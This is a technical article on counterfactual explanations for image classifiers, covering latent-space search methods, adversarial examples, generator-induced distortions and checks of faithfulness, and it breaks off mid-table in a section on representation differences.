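# Counterfactual explanations in a network's representation space, and how to test their faithfulness

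## What a counterfactual explanation is and what it means for one to be faithful

A counterfactual explanation explains a model's decision by describing a slightly different case in which the model would have decided otherwise. In the usual example, a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that the same applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for people subject to automated decisions, who can use them without understanding how the model works internally. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, traces the idea to the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. On their account, "if S were the case, Q would be the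 case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world where S holds. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation is meant to describe the closest input for which the model's decision would be different.

For an image classifier, the explanation is a second picture. The network labels a photograph "not smiling", the method produces a nearly identical photograph that the network labels "smiling", and a viewer compares the two. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) contrasts two such pairs. In one, the mouth changes to a smile. In the other, the face stays the same and a watermark becomes more opaque, which suggests that the network has learned a shortcut, or Clever Hans feature (named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues). The study calls the watermark picture a "false" counterfactual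 because the feature that really separates the classes did not change. A false counterfactual can still be faithful. If the network does rely on the watermark, the picture correctly shows this, and the fault is in the network.

### The classifier and the search for the smallest change

An image classifier has two parts. The encoder F turns an image x into a vector of activations z = F(x), the representation. The head turns z into class scores. In the notation of Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, the head is one linear layer followed by the softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities:

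p = softmax(Wᵀz + b)

Each column of W corresponds to one class, and that class's score is a weighted sum of the entries of z plus an offset from b. The points in representation space where two classes' scores tie therefore form a flat boundary. The same boundary in pixel space has a shape too complicated to write down, because it also depends on how F maps pixels to z.

Given an image x and a target class t, the counterfactual x′ solves

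minimise d(x, x′) subject to class(x′) = t and x′ ∈ M

Here d is a distance measure and M is the data manifold, the set of realistic inputs within the much larger set of possible ones. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues state the problem in nearly this form in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025). The original version from Wachter and colleagues has no M and uses a penalty instead of a strict condition on the class. It minimizes λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where f(x′) is the model's output and y′ is the desired output. The procedure raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

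The choices of d and M matter even with three variables. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, entrance exam score and race, then searched for changes to these inputs that would bring each prediction to the average. The data code race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4, which don't correspond to any real person. Restricting race to 0 or 1 fixed this but exposed another problem. With plain squared distance, the search changed one student's grade-point average from 2.7 to 8.4. When the researchers rescaled each variable by its spread, the search returned a much more sensible 2.9, and most of the change was now in the exam score.

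### Why the smallest change to pixels is usually noise

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 variables. If x′ doesn't have to be realistic and the search measures distance pixel by pixel, it tends to return an adversarial example, which is an input changed in a way that means nothing to people but alters the network's decision. Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name".

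*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows how this can happen with a linear classifier, whose score is w·x, where x holds the pixel values and w holds one weight for each. If every value changes by a small amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, then every change raises the score. The total rise is εmn, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. The effect on the score therefore grows with n, even though no value moves by more than ε.

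Suppose the average weight has size 0.01 and an image scores +5, where any score above zero means "cat". *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives 2|w·x| / ‖w‖₁ as the amount to move each value to reverse the score exactly, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the weights. Here that is 10 divided by about 1,505, or 0.0066 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The score drops to −5 and the picture looks the same. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 0.03 if the weights are all equally large, because its effects on the score mostly cancel.

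For a deep network, the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels takes the place of w. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph by altering each pixel value by 0.007, the smallest step that the photograph's 8-bit encoding can hold. On a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, changes of 0.25 per value raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

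It is less clear whether linearity is the real cause of adversarial examples in deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bending along the adversarial direction than along a random one. This contradicts a literal reading of the linear account, though the arithmetic still shows why tiny changes can be enough. Freiesleben lists several rival theories, including one from Ilyas and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that networks learn patterns that predict the label but that people neither see nor use. If so, an adversarial example may accurately reflect a pattern the network uses, and fail as an explanation only because people learn nothing from it.

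Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples only in whether the changed features mean something to people. In their view, a counterfactual search over income is the same computation as one over pixels, but it explains something because income means something to the applicant. A better distance function does not help, since researchers have flipped classifiers by altering a single pixel, and even a change that sparse explains nothing. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, later identified conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent.

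Freiesleben's definition instead requires an adversarial example to be misclassified relative to the true label, but not to be as close to the original as possible. This works for a zero that a network classifies as a five after someone adds random dots. It works less well for the watermark, where the picture is informative even though the network also gets the true label wrong. Meaning for the viewer seems a better way to distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations.

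### Three different latent spaces

Browne and Swift concluded that the search needs variables with meaning, and that in a deep network these would have to come from the hidden layers. They imagined an explanation that identifies a neuron which generally responds to hubcaps and gives how active it would have to be for the classification to change from "building" to "car". In 2020 they doubted that anyone could find such neurons reliably. Later methods follow the idea more loosely, searching over representations and using a decoder, a model that turns a representation back into an image, to show the result. These methods may involve several networks, so it matters a great deal which network's latent space, or space of representations, they search.

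The representation space being edited may be the classifier's own. Chowdhury and colleagues edit z = F(x), the vector that the classifier's head takes as input, and train a decoder to render the edited vector. The decision boundary is known exactly in this space. Rendering is difficult because training an encoder to classify does not encourage it to keep details that don't help predict the labels, so the decoder has to supply them.

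Or it may be the latent space of a generative model. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, write the problem as a search for a code z′ that minimises

λ₁ · loss(f(D(z′)), t) + λ₂ · d(D(z′), x)

where D is the generative model's decoder and f the classifier. The classifier only ever receives the finished image D(z′). Such images tend to look real, because D has learned to make realistic ones, but the coordinates of the search belong to the generator.

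The third possibility is the latent space of a separate pretrained encoder. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) edit representations from CLIP, a general-purpose image encoder, and decode them into images. In their ImageNet experiments, the classifier under study read features from a different encoder, DINOv3, so the classifier never computed the representations they edited. To choose the edits, they fitted a linear model to the CLIP representations to imitate the classifier. They then ran the real classifier on the decoded images.

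Chowdhury and colleagues object that explanations built with outside encoders and generators neglect the classifier's own features and boundaries. This is a valid warning, but it overstates the problem, because anyone can run a decoded image through the real classifier, whichever space it came from. Working in the classifier's own space doesn't prevent adversarial noise either. When Chowdhury and colleagues trained their decoder with the usual penalty on distance from the original image, it began to produce images that looked like the original but flipped the classifier's decision through imperceptible changes. Farid and colleagues had the same problem in the latent space of an autoencoder, a model trained to compress and restore images. Gradient search there produced only imperceptible, adversarial changes until they used a diffusion model to control the steps.

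### What people ask of a counterfactual

Six properties recur in the literature, and Chowdhury and colleagues list them all.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Validity | The network being explained assigns the counterfactual to the target class |
| Plausibility | The counterfactual looks like real data |
| Proximity | It lies close to the original, by a chosen distance |
| Sparsity | Few meaningful features differ from the original |
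| Diversity | Several counterfactuals for one image differ from one another |
| Faithfulness | The explanation reports what the network itself uses |

Some of these properties, such as proximity and sparsity, can conflict. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a face already on the border between "smiling" and "serious". The nearest counterfactual might be a faint mixture of unrelated pixel changes, but they would prefer one that clearly changes the mouth and leaves everything else the same. That counterfactual is sparser but further from the original image.

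A counterfactual can be plausible without being faithful. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, define a plausible counterfactual as one that could have come from the real data of the target class, and a faithful one as one that could have come from what the model has learned about that class. The two agree only to the extent that the model has learned the data well. To show that a valid counterfactual need not be plausible or faithful, they trained a digit classifier with over 90% accuracy and used three methods to turn a handwritten 9 into a 7. The classifier gave all three results a very high probability of being a 7. One was almost indistinguishable from the original 9, another resembled an adversarial example, and only the third, made with a separate generative model, looked much like a 7. But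 the third may look convincing because of the generative model, and the classifier may not have learned the strokes that make it look like a 7.

The word "fidelity" has more than one meaning in this literature. Altmeyer and colleagues use it to mean agreement with the model's prediction, so every valid counterfactual has full fidelity. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues use it in a stricter sense, to mean a realistic change to which the classifier responds strongly.

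### Darker hair and a beard

Suppose an edit is meant only to darken the hair in a portrait, to test a classifier for blond hair. The decoder returns a lifelike portrait of a man with darker hair but also adds a beard, and the network now classifies the image as "not blond". The image is valid and plausible, but it doesn't show whether the darker hair, the beard or both changed the classification.

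Let h = 1 for dark hair and b = 1 for a beard, with 0 otherwise, and let a positive score mean "blond". The three invented networks below would all have changed their prediction on this portrait.

| Image | Reads hair: 1 − 2h | Reads beard: 1 − 2b | Reads both: 1 − 0.7h − 0.7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dark hair and beard | −1 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Dark hair only | −1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Beard only | 1 | −1 | 0.3 |

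A viewer needs the images that change one thing at a time to tell these networks apart. Someone who saw only the first two images would naturally conclude that hair colour decided the output. That is correct for one network, wrong for another and half right for the last, where neither change is enough alone.

Such mixed edits are common because attributes are correlated in the training data. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits whose attributes are heavily correlated. Moving a face generator along the direction for one attribute could also add or remove a beard or change the length of the hair. Bender, Kunz and colleagues likewise describe methods with a single edit direction that change hair colour and apparent gender together. A network could also plausibly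 rely on the beard. The blond-hair benchmark that Bender, Kunz and colleagues use is designed so that gender predicts the label in 98% of the training images.

People do not always interpret counterfactual images correctly. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), participants used counterfactual images, in which the background changed slightly, to judge which features mattered to a network. Twenty-nine participants saw no change in the background and concluded that it was irrelevant. Another 21 noticed the change. Of these, 12 concluded that the background mattered, and nine thought the change was too subtle to count. Participants who had the counterfactuals made more mistakes about the background than those in the baseline condition.

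### Three claims in one picture

Anyone who offers a counterfactual as faithful is claiming three things:

1. The network's decision changed.
2. The feature that the picture appears to show caused the change.
3. The network uses that feature on ordinary inputs.

The change of decision is the easiest property to check, but a method can still check it incorrectly. It may compute the new decision from the edited representation, or from a surrogate that imitates the classifier. The classifier itself may not assign the same class to the decoded image that the viewer sees.

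Establishing what caused a decision to change takes more than showing that it changed. The decision about the bearded portrait did change, but the cause could have been the hair, the beard, or faint noise that the decoder added and nobody noticed.

We may learn little about a network's everyday behaviour even when we have isolated a cause well. The edit may push a feature further than real photographs ever do. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues also point out that a classifier can have local quirks, even among realistic images, that do not represent how it behaves more generally. One check is to make the same change in real life. The counterfactuals in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) suggested that frowning moves a face classifier from "young" to "old" and that red cheeks count towards "smiling". When the researchers tried both on real faces, frowning changed the prediction,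 and red make-up on the cheeks raised the classifier's confidence in a smile. The classifier's response was therefore not an artefact of the image generator, though we cannot tell from a few trials how many of its usual decisions depend on a frown.

Wachter and colleagues warn that an attribute that stays fixed in a counterfactual may still have influenced the decision. In the law school example, a network that took race as an input scored all the students, but the counterfactuals changed race for Black students and not for white students.

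## Searching in the latent space of a generative model

Most methods for producing counterfactual images search the latent space of a generative model. They leave the classifier fixed and adjust a latent code until the classifier's decision on the decoded image changes.

Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Latent-CF*, reduced this procedure to its simplest form to give researchers a baseline for more complicated methods.

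### Latent-CF step by step

Latent-CF needs a classifier f with accessible gradients and an autoencoder that has learned from the classifier's own training data. The autoencoder has its own encoder E, separate from the classifier's encoder F, and a decoder D. Given an image x and a desired probability p for the target class, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the code z = E(x).
2. Decode it, run the classifier on the result, and compute the loss L(p, f(D(z))), which measures how far the classifier's probability is from p.
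3. If the loss is within a set tolerance, stop and return D(z) as the counterfactual.
4. Otherwise, move z a small step against the gradient of the loss and return to step 2.

The loss doesn't penalize distance from the original, so the result stays close to x only because the search starts at x's latent code and stops as soon as it reaches the target probability p. Balasubramanian and colleagues set p to 0.5, so their counterfactuals lie on the decision boundary. A clear change of class requires a higher p.

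The gradient in step 4 passes through both networks. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and let J be the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix that gives how much each pixel changes when each entry of the code changes. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Jᵀg. A small step of size η therefore changes the image by approximately

Δx = −η J Jᵀ g

A pixel search would change the image by −ηg. In the latent search, the extra factor J Jᵀ removes any part of g that no small change to the code could produce. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. If the code has 64 entries, small changes to it can move the image in at most 64 independent directions at any point, and most patterns of speckled noise can't be made by combining those directions.

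Balasubramanian and colleagues compared Latent-CF with several searches over pixels, using a classifier that tells handwritten 4s from 9s.

| Method | Pixels changed | Time (seconds) | Typicality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pixel search | 96.9% | 0.32 | 0.105 |
| Pixel search with each change scaled by the pixel's usual spread | 46.5% | 0.41 | 0.131 |
| Pixel search guided towards typical members of a class | 15.5% | 7.3 | 0.129 |
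| Latent-CF | 29.7% | 1.38 | 0.133 |

Latent-CF took about four times as long as the plain pixel search and changed less than a third as many pixels. Some of this sparsity arises because an autoencoder trained on digits rarely alters the black border. The typicality score is the average, over all pixels, of how common each pixel's brightness is among real images of the target class. It is computed separately for each pixel, so an image could score well without looking like a digit. Simply rescaling the changes to pixels gave nearly the same score.

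The advantage of latent search over direct search also depends on the number of variables. On loan applications with six variables, Latent-CF and the simple direct searches all changed the same five. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that a classifier with so few inputs is harder to fool with many tiny changes.

### Distance penalties and single steps

An earlier method, REVISE (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019, *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*), uses a variational autoencoder (VAE). Training a VAE also pushes the codes towards a simple probability distribution, so that codes between those of real examples decode sensibly. REVISE minimises the same kind of objective as Farid and colleagues' method, a classification loss plus a weighted distance from the original. The search stops when the decoded example crosses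 the decision boundary.

Joshi and colleagues applied REVISE to credit records. For one client, a method without a generative model produced a counterfactual that raised the latest payment from 80 to 6,010, which is unrealistic. REVISE instead made smaller changes to several variables. But for a neural network classifier, it returned an impossible record, in which the most recent bill was 2,060 but the largest bill in six months was only 1,549. Such errors can occur because a decoder only approximates the data manifold, and they are harder to spot in images of faces than in billing records.

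Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, replaced the repeated search with a single gradient, which they computed at the original code:

z_λ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z

Decoding z_λ for a range of λ gives the frames of a short video. In the chest X-ray videos, the sign of disease grows or fades as λ changes. The range was usually chosen so that the prediction fell by 30% at one end and rose by 5% at the other, so a video may show what changes the prediction without the decision itself changing.

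With a long code, the changes were spotty and did not clearly alter the disease. With a shorter one, the heart visibly grew or shrank, as it should for a classifier that detects enlarged hearts, but when the code was too short, the ribs disappeared. The spotty changes fit the formula for Δx, since a decoder with a long code can reproduce more of the noise in the classifier's gradient. This may also help explain why Farid and colleagues got only imperceptible changes when they searched an autoencoder's latent space directly.

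Two radiologists then viewed 240 X-rays twice, once with conventional heat maps and once with the videos and a map derived from them. The classifier had reported a disease in every image and was wrong in half of them. The videos raised the radiologists' confidence by 0.15 points on a five-point scale when the classifier was right, and by 0.04 points, indistinguishable from no change, when it was wrong. Cohen and colleagues had expected lower confidence in the wrong predictions and worried that the explanations might encourage overconfidence.

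### Finding less obvious changes

The easiest way to change a smile classifier's decision is to change the smile, which tells a developer little. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, designed DiVE to look for other changes that also work. DiVE searches for several changes ε₁, …, εₙ to the code at once and minimises

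Σ loss(f(D(z + εᵢ)), t) + λ · Σ proximity(x, εᵢ) + α · similarity(ε₁, …, εₙ)

The proximity term penalises large changes to both the image and the code, and the last term penalises changes that point in similar directions. The VAE's training encourages a disentangled code, in which each entry controls one visible property. Such a code makes it easier to change one property at a time, but training is not guaranteed to produce it.

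Some versions of DiVE also restrict which entries of the code each search may change. They estimate the influence of entry j from the average of (∂ ln p(y|z)/∂zⱼ)², where p(y|z) is the classifier's probability for class y on the decoded image. They then group the entries so that some searches cannot change the most influential ones. For a classifier of young and old faces, 51% of the explanations from the best version were non-trivial, compared with 5% for an earlier method, Progressive Exaggeration. These explanations can expose a secondary weakness, but reading them as the main reason for a decision would be a mistake, because the restriction deliberately steers some searches away from it.

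*Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations* (Khorram and Li, 2022) removed the separate search for each image. Its method, C3LT, trains a small network g to turn the code of any image in one class into the code of a counterfactual in another. A second network, h, learns the reverse, and training penalises the pair when applying g and then h does not recover the original. Once g is trained, and if an encoder is available, generating a new counterfactual takes only a pass through the networks.

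### Describing the change in words

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, return to a search almost as simple as Latent-CF. Their method, Counterfactual Attacks, repeats the update

z ← z + η · ∂f(D(z))/∂z

until the classifier's output reaches a chosen value. For faces, D is StyleGAN3, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. There is again no distance penalty to tune.

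What they add is a list of the attributes that changed. For each labelled attribute a, such as lipstick or glasses, they train a model gₐ to predict it and compute

φₐ = gₐ(x′) − gₐ(x)

for yes-or-no attributes. Averaging the signed scores over 100 counterfactuals gave a summary for each classifier. For the classifier of young and old faces, for example, make-up, lipstick and arched eyebrows were among the attributes most associated with youth.

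The score φₐ measures how much an attribute changed in the picture, not how much the change affected the decision, because the classifier f does not appear in the formula. If the generator adds a beard whenever it darkens hair, both attributes receive high scores, even for a classifier that ignores beards. The scores can also miss important changes that the dataset does not label. In one counterfactual for a gender classifier, the hair became much shorter, but the dataset has no label for hair length.

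### Diffusion models and newer methods

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. In latent diffusion counterfactual explanations (LDCE), Farid and colleagues encode the original image, add some noise to the code, and use the diffusion model to remove that noise. At each step they decode an estimate of the clean image, run the classifier on it, and use the classifier's gradient to steer the next step towards the target class. Another gradient pulls the image back towards the original.

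LDCE filters the classifier's gradient using the diffusion model. A diffusion model that accepts a class name or text prompt makes slightly different predictions with and without it, and the difference gives the diffusion model's direction towards the class. LDCE divides the latent code into patches and compares this direction with the classifier's gradient in each patch. If the angle between them exceeds a threshold of about 45 to 55 degrees, LDCE sets the classifier's gradient in that patch to zero.

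On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the version without the filter changed the classifier's decision for 98.4% of images. The version with the filter and a model conditioned on class names did so for 83.1%, but its images looked more realistic. Their Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, fell from 21.7 to 14.0. Generating four counterfactuals with the text-conditioned version took 156 seconds on one graphics card.

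Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, use a flow matching model, which learns a velocity v that carries a noisy code towards a realistic one. The classifier contributes a second push, u, towards the target class. When u and v point in partly opposite directions, CLEAR splits u into a component along v and a component at right angles to it. It keeps the second and reduces the first by a fraction

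β = −cos(u, v)/τ, limited to between 0 and 1

with τ set to 0.5. A mild conflict therefore costs the classifier little of its influence, and a conflict with a cosine of −0.5 or below removes the opposing component completely. Across five tasks, CLEAR kept between 83% and 89% of the opposing component.

CLEAR also limits where the image can change. It finds the regions that most influence the target class, restricts the classifier's guidance to them, and then copies the original pixels back everywhere else. On a smile classifier for celebrity portraits, it changed 99.6% of decisions and reached an FID of 2.18, compared with 13.6 for LDCE. Farid and colleagues point out that FID favours methods that leave most of a photograph unchanged. On a corrected version of the measure, the gap is smaller, with 17.4 for CLEAR and 25.8 for LDCE.

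*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the same group's other 2026 method, works with noisy pixels instead of a compressed code. It adds noise to the image once and repeatedly adjusts the result at that fixed noise level. After each adjustment, a generative model predicts the clean image in one step, and the process stops when the target class reaches a probability of 0.85. FiRe made 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.37 minutes, about three times as fast as the strongest earlier method in the comparison. That time excludes training a generator for each dataset, which took between 8.5 and 20.4 hours on four graphics cards.

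Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, kept the autoencoder and added an explicit measure of plausibility. Their method, PLACE, minimises a weighted sum of four terms. The first three penalise a target-class probability below 0.5 plus a chosen margin, distance between the original and counterfactual codes, and visible difference between the two images. The fourth, −log p(z′|t), penalises a counterfactual code z′ that has a low probability density among codes of the target class t. PLACE calculates this density with a type of network called a normalizing flow.

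On handwritten digits, PLACE's codes had higher densities than REVISE's. On celebrity faces, REVISE's codes had a slightly higher log density (−1,909 against −1,951), but its images had a far worse FID (443 against 124). A code can have a high estimated density and still decode to an unrealistic face.

### How the generator shapes the answer

The formula for Δx also shows how a generator can change the content of an explanation. We can describe the portrait from the previous section with two numbers, one for how dark the hair is and one for how much beard there is. If the classifier's score for "not blond" depends only on the hair, its gradient is g = (1, 0), and the search moves the image in the direction J Jᵀ g.

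| What one entry of the code controls | J | Resulting change (hair, beard) |
|---|---|---|
| Hair alone | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Hair and beard together | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Beard alone | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

The three decoders give different results for the same classifier. With the first decoder, only the hair changes. With the second, the beard changes as much as the hair, even though the classifier's gradient for the beard is zero. With the third, the search cannot start, because the decoder cannot draw the feature that the classifier uses.

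Rodríguez and colleagues measured this kind of distortion with two smile classifiers. They trained one on portraits in which the men smiled and the women did not, so that it confused smiling with gender, and the other on data without this bias. They made counterfactuals for both and used a separate classifier to count how often a person's apparent gender changed. They compared this with how often it should have changed, which they estimated from each smile classifier's measured bias.

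| Smile classifier | Target | Gender should change | Gender changed with DiVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Smiling | 75% | 22% |
| Biased | Not smiling | 67% | 36% |
| Unbiased | Smiling | 4% | 10% |
| Unbiased | Not smiling | 0% | 7% |

The explanations overstated the role of gender for the unbiased classifier and greatly understated it for the biased one. Two other methods erred in the same directions. The generator may not account for all of the understatement, because a search can stop once changing the smile flips the decision, even if changing the gender would also have flipped it. Whatever the cause, someone who estimated the bias by counting gender changes would have greatly underestimated it.

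A generator is also mostly limited to what it learned in training. Cohen and colleagues warn that a decoder that is not expressive enough cannot correctly represent the features a classifier uses. Farid and colleagues expect general-purpose diffusion models to do worse on specialised material such as biomedical images. They add that social biases in these models may appear in the counterfactuals and mislead people. If most nurses in a model's training data are women, a counterfactual that turns a doctor into a nurse could also change the person's gender, even if the classifier does not use gender.

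Some techniques that make images more realistic give the generator even more control. LDCE's filter removes the classifier's gradient wherever it conflicts with the diffusion model's representation of the target class. If a classifier has learned to recognise horses from a photographer's watermark, the diffusion model is unlikely to associate the two, so the filter may delete the signal that would have exposed the shortcut. The filter lowers the share of changed decisions from 98.4% to 83.1%, which confirms that it removes changes the classifier responds to, though many of these are probably adversarial noise. CLEAR's mask carries a similar risk because it excludes evidence outside the selected region from the explanation.

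### The objection that the latent space belongs to another network

Chowdhury and colleagues' objection to outside generators applies to these searches, because the properties that the codes control may not match the classifier's own concepts.

One reply, besides the final check on the real classifier, is that the classifier's gradient still determines which of the available changes the method makes. Cohen and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They used the same autoencoder to explain different chest X-ray classifiers. For an enlarged heart, one classifier's explanation highlighted mainly one side of the heart, while another's highlighted both. Since the autoencoder was the same, the difference came from the classifiers.

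They also replaced a classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the explanations. This should destroy any explanation that depends on what the classifier has learned. The maps made from their counterfactuals diverged from the original maps faster than those from three gradient-based methods did. The maps from one of those three methods barely changed even when much of the network was random.

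The reply does not hold for every method. Farid and colleagues examined DVCE, an earlier diffusion method that combines the gradient of the classifier under study with that of a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples. Over 100 images, the two gradients were more than 60 degrees apart in about 98% of cases, and in those cases DVCE relied largely on the second classifier. Some of the resulting images looked much like those DVCE produced without the classifier under study. DVCE still changed that classifier's decision on 84% of ImageNet images, so a high success rate does not prove that the classifier under study determined what the picture shows.

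Tests on new photographs can provide better evidence. When Farid and colleagues used LDCE to correct a classifier's mistakes on young bald eagles, the counterfactuals gave the birds the white heads of adults. The researchers then found 50 photographs of young bald eagles online, and the classifier misclassified 88% of them. The explanation had led them to a repeatable weakness, but young eagles also differ from adults in other ways, so the error rate alone does not show that the missing white head caused the errors.

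*Clarity* (2022) removes the mismatch between the two networks by training a new classifier directly on the VAE's codes. The gradient no longer has to pass through the decoder and an image classifier, so it is up to ten times faster to compute. But the resulting counterfactuals explain the new classifier, and there is no reason to assume that a network already in use makes its decisions in the same way.

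The objection matters most when a search finds nothing. If the decoded image changes the classifier's decision, there is at least an image to examine. But if no counterfactual adds a watermark, the classifier may not use watermarks, or the generator may be unable to draw them.

### What to check before choosing a generator

The simplest check is to encode and decode some images without editing them, and compare the results with the originals. Goldwasser and Hooker found faces for which this step alone altered the profile, the eyes or the hair. When Zeng and colleagues turned off the last step of CLEAR, which copies in pixels from the original image, reconstruction left small changes outside the region selected for editing. The average error over the whole image can be low even when reconstruction removes a watermark or a small lesion, because these cover few pixels. It is better to compare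 the features that might matter to the classifier.

The most accurate reconstruction does not always give the best explanation. Cohen and colleagues found that longer latent codes, which keep more detail, produced less meaningful edits. Copying the original pixels back outside the edited region, as CLEAR does, preserves the background but doesn't correct errors inside that region.

The next check compares f(D(E(x))) with f(x) to see whether reconstruction alone changes the classifier's decision. Suppose a classifier gives the original photograph a 90% probability of "smiling", the unedited reconstruction 60%, and the final counterfactual 45%. Reconstruction caused two thirds of the drop, before the search began. In the worst case, the classifier already assigns the reconstruction to the target class. The loop in Latent-CF or Counterfactual Attacks can then stop immediately and return an image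 that differs from the original only through reconstruction error.

For this reason, the unedited reconstruction is a better baseline than the original photograph. Cohen and colleagues start their plots from the classifier's prediction on the reconstruction, and they make their difference maps by subtracting the reconstruction from each edited image. Reporting how many decisions change through reconstruction alone is also useful, since a method's success rate may otherwise include them.

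Finally, the generator's training data should cover what the classifier might have learned. Joshi et al. and Balasubramanian et al. train both networks on the same data. The generator can then learn any shortcuts in that data, but it may also learn the same correlations and so link attributes that the explanation needs to separate. A generator trained on other data may avoid those correlations but learn different ones, and its data may not contain the shortcut.

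A generative model can still be useful when its training data differ somewhat from the classifier's. Rodríguez and colleagues trained DiVE's autoencoder on one set of Latin letters and used it to explain a classifier of different letters, whose fonts they had deliberately linked to the labels. DiVE still found useful counterfactuals. This was a fairly easy test, because letters share many strokes, whereas a chest X-ray has much less in common with the photographs used to train a general-purpose model.

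A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a shortcut, such as a watermark, can test whether the generator reproduces it. They can take a photograph with the watermark, remove the watermark by hand from a copy, and run both versions through the encoder and decoder. If the two reconstructions look the same, that generator cannot be relied on to reveal whether the classifier uses the watermark.

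## Comparing representations before and after a perturbation

A developer who has two versions of a photograph, one with a watermark and one without, can learn something about the classifier without using a generator at all. They run both versions through the classifier's encoder and subtract:

Δz = F(x′) − F(x)

x is the original image and x′ is the changed one. The representation difference, the vector Δz, is the resulting change in the network's activations at a chosen layer. The researcher chooses how to change the image and then measures the effect inside the network, whereas the searches in the previous section start from a desired decision and look for an image that produces it.

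If a layer's representation differs before and after a perturbation, the perturbation reached that layer, but the network's decision may not have depended on the difference.

### Choosing the layer and the change

The last layer before the head is the simplest to work with, because a linear head makes it easy to calculate how a difference in the representation affects the class scores. An earlier convolutional layer produces a grid of cells, each holding a vector of activations for one part of the image, so a difference there also has a location. However, later layers may amplify or discard that difference.

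Covering part of the image is the easiest perturbation, but the network may respond to the cover itself. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant regions, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. In an example from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), masking a small part of a photograph, wherever that part was, made convolutional networks choose the wrong class.

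Researchers can measure this bias by masking many images at random and comparing how often the classifier predicts each class before and after. Sridhar and colleagues reduce it with a linear correction to the class scores. The correction improves the scores for masked images but doesn't change the representation, so Δz still includes the response to the black patches.

Inpainting replaces the covered region with generated content that fits the surroundings. The result looks more natural, but the inpainting model has its own biases and may also alter other parts of the image. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) checked for these effects by regenerating every edited image with a second, very different inpainting model. The main findings stayed the same, so they probably did not come from the biases of one model.

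A third option is to change one meaningful property. *V-SEAM* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, edits an object, an attribute or a relation between objects. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) uses pairs of images that differ in one known respect, because noise and masks make images unnatural. But if the two images are separate photographs, their backgrounds may also differ, and Δz will include that difference.

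Both images need the same preprocessing, and any random parts of the network, such as dropout, must be off. Otherwise even two runs on the same image would produce different representations.

### Comparing with irrelevant changes

Almost any visible edit changes the representation, so a difference is informative only when compared with others. To compare regions of the same image, *RELAX* (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2021) masks the image in many ways and measures how similar each masked version's representation is to the original's. It then maps the regions that most influence the representation. The method needs no classifier, so the map cannot show which regions influence a decision.

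In *CI-JEPA*, Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026) add a predictor to I-JEPA, a method that trains an encoder without labels by having it predict the representations of hidden parts of an image. The new predictor estimates Δz, the difference an edit makes to the representation, and is trained on the error between the estimated and actual differences. They then measure and compare the actual differences for three kinds of edit to photographs of flowers.

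| Edit | Average length of Δz | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
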